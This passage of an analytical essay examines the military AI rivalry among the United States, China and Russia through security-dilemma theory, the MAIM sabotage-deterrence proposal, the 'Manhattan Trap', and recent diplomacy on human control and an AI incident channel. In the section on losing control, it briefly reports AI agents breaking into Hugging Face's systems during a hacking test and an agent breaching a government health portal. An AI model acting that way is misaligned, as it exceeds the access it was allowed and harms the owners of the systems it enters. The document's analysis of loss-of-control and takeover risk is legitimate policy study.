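The slogan contains two motives. A state that wants to catch up could stop once it was level, but one that wants to overtake has no reason to stop there. Richardson would have put the wish to catch up in $k$. Russian officials also contradict one another about Russia's position. Some warned of falling behind, but the deputy defence minister, Ruslan Tsalikov, said in 2021 that Russia already had the potential to lead the world.

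The war in Ukraine has probably driven much of Russia's practical work on military AI since 2022 more directly than the American AI programme has. Ukrainian jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both armies want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Russia would want such drones even if the United States had no AI programme, although Western help for Ukraine makes it hard to separate the war's influence from that of the United States.

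#### Budgets

Spending would be the natural measure of $x$ and $y$, but none of the three governments publishes a total for military AI that outsiders could compare with the others'. China and Russia keep most of the details of their defence budgets secret. The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. These figures measure different things, because most of the larger sum was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, but someone in Moscow or Beijing who compared them would see what looked like a sevenfold rise in a year.

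All three governments give their rivals as a reason for military AI, and in a few cases a rival shaped the programme. The record does not show how much smaller the programmes would have been without a rival, and officials who want money have an incentive to mention a foreign threat. Zatsepina cites a prediction that any country that puts AI into its command and control will push others to do the same. This has not yet been tested for nuclear command, because no government is known to have given AI a formal role in nuclear decisions.

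### Is it an arms race?

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. She found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for competition in AI as a whole, mainly because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. They accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications.

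This seems right as a matter of definition, since a hospital that uses AI to read scans is not arming anyone. But the definition does not remove the security dilemma, because each side responds to what it believes the other could use militarily. If Chinese planners think that American commercial data centres could be turned over to the army within weeks, they will respond to the data centres. Calling all of AI an arms race encourages them to think this way.

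One study in Hatz's review instead compares AI with the Space Race, in which both superpowers spent heavily for prestige. Prestige would belong in $g$, which reassurance would do little to reduce.

Another study combines the security dilemma with features of patent races, where being first matters most and nobody knows how far off the finish is. In that model, the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Investment in safety can raise the total risk, because competitors who feel safer deploy less mature systems sooner.

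### Why a belief in a decisive lead is dangerous

The patent comparison fits best if the winner of an AI race would stay ahead for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most or all of AI research, so that human ability no longer limits progress and each generation of AI builds the next one faster. Any lead would grow, and the leader could use it to develop weapons and defences that neutralised everyone else's.

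A hypothetical example shows why a lead in AI might grow. If AI doubles in ability every six months, a country that is six months ahead will always be twice as capable as its rival. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, the leader will be some 26 times as capable after about 27 months, with the rival still only six months behind. Such growth could not continue for long, because the leader's ability would grow without limit within 30 months, but a government in second place would be very alarmed well before then.

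A state that believes AI could give one side a decisive lead needs to be far more confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If it would lose 99 times as much by being wrong as it would gain from mutual restraint, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure. In an ordinary arms race, a state that falls behind can spend more the next year, but one that expects to fall permanently behind may think it has to act before the gap becomes too wide.

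This fear has led people to consider attacking a rival early. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States then lived with a nuclear-armed China, which suggests governments can tolerate a loss of advantage they had once thought intolerable. But China's bomb did not threaten to disarm the United States, as a rival's decisive lead in AI supposedly would.

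Amadori and colleagues contrast the dominance doctrine with what they call the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over many human jobs without producing weapons that would let one country prevail over all the others. If they are right, racing for a decisive lead is mostly a waste of money. But a government that agrees with them still has to worry about a rival that does not.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

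In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the great powers would not let one another win such a race. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, and they think the prospect of sabotage would deter such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

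The attacks they have in mind form a ladder:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

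In their view, defence is impractical because above-ground data centres cannot be protected from hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even then, insiders and hackers could reach them.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want large data centres to be far from cities, and recommend inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

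One weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that under MAIM a state attacks first, based on a judgement about what a rival's software will be able to do, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack that everyone can see.

That judgement could often be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the world's next 100 large training runs are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognise four of them but wrongly suspect one in ten of the other 95. They would then suspect 13 or 14 runs, and about 70 per cent of these would be ordinary.

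MAIM could also make crises less stable. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its projects, spread them out, work faster or attack the saboteur's computers first. The spying needed to enforce MAIM would be, and would look like, preparation for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that this is better than an unrestrained race. It might be, if both sides understood the rules, but neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly that it accepts them.

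Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that states would carry out such threats. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and a physical attack on the United States or China would be extremely risky because both have nuclear weapons. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction and not risk a war over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. It would also rise around Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

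No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI training. This may mean that nobody has tried, that attempts have stayed secret, or that nobody has yet seen a project worth attacking.

#### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

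If American superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the chips, electricity and people involved would be hard to hide. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety.

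Spying presents a similar problem, because the American lead would disappear if China could steal the results, and China would have more reason to attack if it could not. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. But players in such a game know that superintelligence is possible and close, while real leaders would have to decide without knowing either.

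The other two dangers they describe would remain even if nobody attacked. An advantage large enough to overwhelm every army would probably require very sudden progress, which would leave people less time to learn how to control the AI. Whoever controlled it would also gain enormous power at home, so an American government or company that won the race in order to protect democracy might destroy it.

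Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, the same game as Jervis's Stag Hunt. They value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is only slightly above 11 per cent.

The test is this easy only because restraint alone is barely worse than mutual racing. But the argument's premise is that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of one that had it. If restraint alone were worth −80 instead of 0, the state would need to be 91 per cent confident.

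Another of their examples shows how a cautious government might choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, which would mean human extinction. They also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, which they consider just as bad. They would therefore build their own. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, they would hold back.

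Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This may be too optimistic, since companies already train their largest commercial models in enormous data centres, and a project aimed at military dominance might look much the same from outside.

#### Losing control

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of racing: that the rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would reduce the risk of losing control, because the leader would have time to slow down and work on safety. They reply that he assumed China would not attack in the meantime and the American government would use its lead to work on safety.

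They also think that the least careful competitor could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten groups could each build a dangerous system and each had a 95 per cent chance of deciding against it, the chance that all ten would hold back is only about 60 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently. A race would probably lower the chance further, because each group would know that the others might go ahead.

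There is already some evidence that AI systems can break rules in pursuit of a goal. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People discovered the break-in and stopped it, so it was not the kind of loss of control that Rendall and colleagues fear most. But it happened in a test that OpenAI, one of the best-equipped AI companies in the world, had designed itself.

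Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with an AI race, in which they fear officials could come to accept a chance of disaster above 10 per cent because losing to a rival would seem worse.

### Is AI research yet self-sustaining?

The fear of a decisive lead depends on the prospect of AI that can improve AI with little human help. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does excellent research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.

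Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible, because AI agents are now crucial to AI engineering. That is a reasonable description of late 2026. At the leading companies, agents do much of the programming for new models, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can carry out the later stages of training a language model on their own. But people still choose the research priorities, so this remains what Hendrycks and colleagues call assisted research.

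A large share of the work is also not the same as a large gain in speed. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and does it $m$ times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}.$$

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating half of the work doubles the speed of research, and automating 80 per cent makes it almost five times as fast. The tenfold speed-up requires automating about 91 per cent, so the last tasks left to people would matter more than the many already automated. The formula may overstate the speed-up, because experiments also need chips, which 10,000 artificial researchers would have to share.

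Faster research may not sustain itself either, because discoveries tend to become harder as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates if each doubling of AI's ability still makes the next one quicker, and otherwise slows after a burst. As with Richardson's $k$, a small difference near the threshold determines whether the process settles. Nobody has publicly measured which side of the threshold AI research is on.

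Sceptics quoted by Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change a military balance. An AI could design a better submarine sensor in an afternoon, but a navy would still need years to build and deploy thousands of them. Other critics expect spying to make any lead short-lived.

This might not reassure a rival government. The company doing the research can see how much of it still depends on people, but a foreign intelligence agency sees mainly new models, new data centres and the company's own claims. Those claims are a poor guide, because a company has reason to exaggerate how far its AI can improve itself when it wants investment and to play it down when it fears regulation or sabotage.

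## Whether the rivals only want security

A foreign intelligence agency that counts new data centres still has to judge what the other government wants them for. Calling the AI rivalry a security dilemma assumes that each government wants them for its own safety. But if one of the three powers is set on taking territory or coercing its neighbours, its aims cause the conflict, and a rival that holds back may only make an attack easier. This is the strongest objection to the argument, and facts about software cannot settle it.

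### Two models with opposite advice

In a 1976 book, Jervis compared two accounts of how states end up at war. The spiral model is the security dilemma, in which both sides arm out of fear. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and tests the other for weakness. If the defender gives way over something small, the aggressor expects it to give way over something larger, so even minor concessions are dangerous. The usual example of the spiral model is 1914, and the usual example of the deterrence model is Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

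The two models lead to opposite policies, and the wrong choice does harm because threats make a frightened rival more frightened and concessions encourage an aggressor. Experience may not correct the mistake. If a rival responds to a firm policy with hostility, one official will conclude that the policy provoked the rival and another that it was not firm enough. They would learn more by trying restraint and seeing how the rival responds, but an official who believes in the deterrence model will not want to.

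### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

Historians can test the two models on the Cold War better than on any current rivalry, because some of the archives are open. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued that behaviour alone rarely shows which model fits, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, private papers should show that leaders regretted the conflict and would have settled for what they had, but feared that the other side would exploit any concession.

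Jervis did not find this on the Soviet side. Stalin pressed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey, and he authorised North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, convinced that the United States would not resist. Jervis doubts that anything short of a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe, with much of the continent deferring to Moscow, would have made Stalin feel safe. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. His successors expected the world to turn communist and thought they had a duty to help. In January 1967 the Politburo adopted a memorandum in which the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wrote that the United States could not stop the spread of communism.

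The United States had more to lose and would gladly have kept the status quo. But its leaders did not think the status quo would last, so from 1948 they aimed to reduce Soviet power, partly through covert action. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which fear drives the conflict but no reassurance could remove it. Two states that each feel safe only with the larger army are in the same position, because they cannot both be safe even if safety is all they want.

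Robert Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was, at best, a clash of social systems. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being surprised by this. He asked, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" and Jervis replied with questions. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis admits to having given different answers over the years. This is partly excusable, because Soviet documents rarely show how much the leaders feared the West. He also warned that people may like the security dilemma as an explanation because it blames nobody.

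Jervis made a partial exception for the arms competition. Once the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability, in the mid-1960s, he found that leaders on both sides sought more weapons because they feared falling behind, not to gain political leverage. The Soviet army in Europe was a clearer case of a security dilemma. It was large and arranged for attack, so the West had to assume the worst and developed more nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. Yet the Soviet archives had revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. An arms race can therefore be a security dilemma even when the wider conflict is not.

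### Tang's stricter test

In *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (2010), the Chinese political scientist Shiping Tang argues that a security dilemma can exist only between benign states, meaning states that do not intentionally threaten others. He considers Stalin's Soviet Union malign, so he rejects the term for Stalin's time and regards the years from about 1944 to 1948 as a spiral without a security dilemma.

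Tang also rejects the idea of defensive expansion. In his view, a state that conquers a neighbour to feel safer has malign intentions, even if its motive is fear. Glaser, by contrast, separates insecurity from greed because they call for different responses. Tang's test is easier to apply because outsiders don't need to know why a state conquered its neighbour. However, it does not distinguish a frightened conqueror from a greedy one, and a government needs that distinction to judge whether reassurance could have prevented the war.

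Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) uses Tang's description of two peaceful states to warn how easily such states can blunder into war. But Tang himself argues that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead to war. If he is right, states with incompatible aims are the most likely to fight.

One can judge which diagnosis fits today's rivals by asking whether their aims are compatible, whether each fears attack, and whether either would believe the other's reassurances.

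### The United States and Russia

Russia and the West have incompatible aims in Ukraine. Russia claims Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions, and most other states reject the claim. Putin has said much that supports Kroenig's view that Russia is revisionist, meaning that it wants to overturn the existing order. In 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in June 2022 he compared his war to Peter the Great's, which he said had taken back Russian land. Neither statement was mainly about fear of attack.

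Others think fear explains more of Russia's behavior. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2014 that the West had provoked Russia by expanding NATO, and especially by promising in 2008 that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join. Russia's draft treaties of December 2021 would have barred Ukraine from NATO and pulled the alliance's forces back from Eastern Europe. Russia could have made these demands out of fear or to gain more freedom to act in the region.

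Events since then fit Kroenig's reading better:

- In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm that American launchers in Romania and Poland held no cruise missiles, which had been a Russian complaint for years. Russia treated the offer as secondary and invaded a month later.
- When Finland joined NATO in 2023, the alliance's land border with Russia roughly doubled. Russia continued to send troops from that region to fight in Ukraine.
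- Reuters reported in September 2022 that, early in the war, Putin had rejected a provisional deal, reached by his own envoy, that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO. The Kremlin denied this.

None of this is conclusive. Someone who thinks Ukraine matters to Russia's security in a way that Finland does not could accept the first two points and doubt the third.

The two sides' aims are closer on nuclear weapons, since both want to be able to retaliate and neither wants a nuclear war. Both have also been careful. NATO has armed Ukraine without openly joining the fighting, and Russia has not openly attacked the bases in Poland that supply Ukraine. Jervis noticed similar caution in the Cuban missile crisis, when fear made each side press less hard than it could have. He thought Khrushchev could probably have got Kennedy to promise publicly, not just secretly, to remove American missiles from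 Turkey.

Neither side would easily believe the other's reassurances. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. Russian leaders say Western governments promised in 1990 not to expand NATO, though historians dispute what those governments meant.

### The United States and China

Tiong and Li (2023), in *The US-China Security Dilemma*, explain the recent rise in tension as a security dilemma in both military and economic matters, and want leaders to keep easing it by talking to each other. Their explanation fits chip controls and nuclear forces fairly well, because each side could in principle have what it needs without endangering the other. It fits Taiwan badly, because Washington and Beijing could understand each other perfectly and still want different things there.

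China regards Taiwan as its territory, and a Chinese law of 2005 permits force if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. The United States says it opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. To a Chinese official, unification would restore China's borders, and American arms sales interfere in an unfinished civil war. By Tang's test, China's threats of force against the island are malign. The Chinese official could use the same test to call the United States malign for arming what he considers a Chinese province, so the test doesn't settle whose territory Taiwan is.

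Defensive weapons do not help much either, although Jervis thought a clear difference between defence and attack would nearly end the dilemma. The American scholar Thomas Christensen pointed out in 1999 that China uses the threat of force to deter Taiwan from declaring independence. Missile defences on the island cannot attack anyone, but they would weaken that threat and make independence safer to declare, so China could see them as offensive.

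Chinese planners have reason to worry about their ability to retaliate and about a blockade of China's trade. American planners worry mainly about their forces and allies in Asia, not about an unprovoked attack on the United States.

Each government has offered reassurance that the other found hard to accept. In November 2023 Xi Jinping told Joe Biden, according to an American official, that China had no plans to invade Taiwan in 2027 or 2035. American intelligence officials had said Xi told his army to be able to invade by 2027. Both accounts could be true, since armies prepare for wars their governments have not decided to fight. Washington says it does not support Taiwanese independence, but Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and his aides then said policy had not changed.

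### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both claim all of Kashmir, and Pakistan has tried harder to change the line that divides it. Pakistan also has good reason to fear India, which helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh in 1971.

Reassurance between India and Pakistan has a bad record. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, rode a bus to Lahore, where he and his Pakistani counterpart signed a declaration promising steps to reduce nuclear risks. Pakistani soldiers were already moving into positions across the Line of Control at Kargil, and the two armies were fighting there by May. Still, rivals with incompatible aims can evidently cooperate on a danger they share. The two governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, and did so even in January 2002, when both armies had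 mobilised.

India also has to think about China. Its longest-range missiles make most sense as a deterrent against Beijing, but they still alarm Pakistan. Tang limits his discussion to pairs of states and grants that a third party makes the problem more complex. That is a considerable limitation, because people now apply the theory to the United States, Russia and China together.

### Arms programmes with causes at home

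Arms programmes can also grow for reasons that have little to do with a rival. Armed services want new equipment, companies want contracts, and politicians want jobs and prestige. Jervis lists this among the alternative explanations of the Cold War, and notes that some historians trace Soviet foreign policy to power struggles inside the Politburo. Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, argues that US and Chinese security bureaucracies both encourage mistrust and hawkish policies.

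Some Cold War weapons decisions are hard to explain by security alone. By late 1961 American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, and later evidence put the number at about four. The Kennedy administration still settled on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By one account, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought Congress would not accept fewer. In the 1970s Soviet forces deployed two new missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19, that did nearly the same job. They came from rival design bureaus, and fear of the United States does not explain why the Soviet Union needed both.

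AI companies have similar incentives. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the AI race to China if its companies were not free to train models on copyrighted material. OpenAI may have been sincere, but it was also facing copyright lawsuits and had reason to want officials to believe this.

Each explanation predicts something different:

| Evidence | Fear of the rival | Wish to expand | Causes at home |
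|---|---|---|---|
| What the state buys | Answers to particular weapons the rival has | Forces for taking territory or coercing others | Whatever its services and firms like to make, including duplicates |
| When spending rises | After the rival builds | When it sees an opportunity | When contracts run out or elections approach |
| What it does if the rival verifiably cuts back | Slows down | Builds on and presses harder | Builds on, but presses no harder |
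| What leaders say in private | They worry about attack | They discuss gains | They discuss budgets and careers |

Evidence about a rival's motives may be wrong even when it looks clear. In 1979 Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." Americans often repeated the line, which, if true, would count against fear as the cause of the Soviet build-up. Four years later the CIA revised its estimates and concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since the mid-1970s.

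The evidence on military AI is even thinner, and it is mixed. The Pentagon's Replicator programme fits the explanation that states arm out of fear. But Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China looks more like a result of commercial pressure, and Russia developed much of its drone software for a war of conquest. Private papers would help most, but none of the three governments will open theirs for decades.

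### When an expansionist state is also afraid

Glaser notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a greedy state may want security as well. Russia is probably one. It went to war for territory and influence, but it may also sincerely fear American missile defences.

A simple model shows why neither standard policy is safe against a state like this. Let $G$ be what its leader expects to gain by attacking, $W$ what he fears losing if he waits, and $C$ the expected cost of the attack. He attacks if

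$$G + W > C.$$

Suppose $G$ is 30, $W$ is 20 and $C$ is 60, in invented units, so that he holds back. His rival can then change its forces in several ways:

| The rival's step | $G + W$ | $C$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds weapons that could disarm him | 30 + 50 = 80 | 75 | He attacks |
| Withdraws forces | 30 + 10 = 40 | 35 | He attacks |
| Adds defences that cannot threaten him | 30 + 20 = 50 | 75 | He holds back |

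The spiral model emphasizes $W$ and the deterrence model emphasizes $C$. Against a state that is both expansionist and afraid, the rival has to raise $C$ by more than it raises $W$. Software that tracks mobile missile launchers probably raises both, while better protection for the rival's own command networks raises mainly $C$.

Much of Zatsepina's argument holds even if a rival is expansionist. An expansionist government also wants to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so software that misreads its intentions is dangerous whatever those intentions are. The nuclear competition can still be a security dilemma, as it probably was after the mid-1960s. But her argument does not support restraint in military AI generally. For example, if Western governments stopped helping Ukraine with drones that can resist jamming, Russia would find it easier to take more land.

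The nuclear competition is hard to separate from the political conflict. Jervis writes that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba for greater security against an American first strike, which sounds defensive. He wanted that security so he could put pressure on West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But the purpose of that pressure was probably to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. Whether the missiles count as defensive or offensive depends on how far back one traces his motives.

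China's new missiles raise the same problem. Because they protect its ability to retaliate, they might also make its leaders more willing to risk a war over Taiwan. American restraint towards Russia's deterrent does little to embolden Russia, because that deterrent was already secure when Russia invaded Ukraine. China is still building a secure deterrent. If the United States accepted this without trying to counter it, a nuclear war begun out of panic would become less likely, but a conventional war over Taiwan might become more likely.

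## What could ease the rivalry

A step that reassures a frightened government can also make an attack easier for an ambitious one, so governments tend to begin with steps that require little of them. Promises require the least, followed by talks and hotlines, then sacrifices that a state makes on its own. Limits that foreign inspectors could check require the most.

### Promises to keep humans in control

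In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pentagon had already gone further in its 2022 posture review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a nearly identical promise that year.

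Taken literally, the word "informing" extends the 2022 promise to warning and advice, while the Biden-Xi statement applies only to the decision itself. It is unclear whether the 2022 wording still binds anyone in Washington, because Colby has said that the 2018 review is sufficient. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy to require "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, but that wording does not mention advice.

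Russia has made no comparable promise, although its doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Western analysts believe it still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that could send launch orders to the missiles after an attack killed the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker reportedly have to take the last step. If so, Russia could truthfully promise human control, but the promise might raise questions about a system it prefers to keep obscure.

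Many United Nations members support such rules, but the states that matter most do not. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a general, non-binding resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A year later, more than 110 states voted for another non-binding resolution to ask nuclear powers to keep humans in control of command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

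Even if every nuclear power made and kept such a promise, most of the problem would remain. In the earlier example, State B's warning system would satisfy the Biden-Xi wording because a leader made the final choice, no matter how much of the preceding work the software did. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the head of US Strategic Command in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) as saying that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to interpret large amounts of data. The Biden-Xi statement does not forbid this use.

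Keeping a human in control protects against false alarms only to the extent that he overrules the machine. If software raises a false alarm once in 27 years and officers dismiss nine false alarms in ten, one gets past them about once in 270 years. If they are hurried or trust the software too much, and dismiss only three in ten, one gets past them about once in 39 years.

Promises not to automate launch orders address one narrow cause of the race, the fear that a rival will do so and react faster. They do not reduce the risk that rivals will misread each other's doctrine, or replace the data lost with the treaties. Outsiders cannot verify the promises. Most leaders will probably keep them, because few want to hand their own authority to a machine. But a government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders would have the strongest reason to cheat.

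### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Talks could do more to reduce misreading. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government wrote "AI".

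Before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The incident channel could help when AI agents break into computer systems, a danger that hardly existed a few years ago. The Hugging Face break-in was one case, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. If an American company's agent wandered into a computer that China's missile forces used, Chinese officers would have good reason to suspect an attack.

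Saying that the intrusion was an accident would not be enough to convince the Chinese, because a real attacker would say the same. The Americans would be more convincing if they named the machines the agent had entered and explained how to remove it, since the Chinese could then check. But these details might also reveal how the agent got in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

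Triolo also points out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about, so both would first have to make their AI companies report serious ones. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two governments to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of any incident in a nuclear command system should reach both leaders quickly.

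#### Whether anyone would answer the phone

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. China's record with such channels is less encouraging. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials on the phone for hours. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan.

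Some Chinese analysts argue that a reliable hotline would encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. China also gains some leverage from having contacts it can break off.

Military contacts have nevertheless grown since the September summit, when the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished in early December, partly because American officials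 disagreed about it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time that year.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of sharing anything. McGuire still thinks talking could help each government understand the risks.

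Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes Russia, the country Zatsepina worries about most. The five recognised nuclear powers have discussed doctrine, and in 2015 they published a joint glossary of nuclear terms under China's leadership. A glossary is a modest achievement, but it is useful because *sderzhivanie* and "deterrence" have different meanings. The nuclear-risk dialogue promised at Shenzhen could take up harder questions, such as what each side would infer if the other dispersed its launchers. Both sides could then use the answers to correct the assumptions in their software. Nobody could verify the answers directly, but officers could compare them with how the other side behaves in exercises.

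### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

A day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on a much broader principle than Biden and Xi had. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The principle would apply to conventional war as well as nuclear weapons.

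The evidence for the agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks mentioned it. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military AI. Perhaps the two men agreed in conversation and Beijing did not want to commit itself in writing, or perhaps Bessent made a general remark sound more specific.

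The agreement's terms also need definitions. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, a general could authorise a thousand drones to choose their own targets for a week without breaking the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

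Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He would like researchers to develop concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, because few exist. Participants in the AI dialogue could then discuss something more definite than "human control".

Bessent insisted that the agreement did not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and events around the summit support him. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, recalls that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous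 Warfare Command on 30 September, four days after the Washington summit ended. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that when Trump announced joint safety measures with Xi at a press conference, he also said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad.

### Signals that an aggressor would not send

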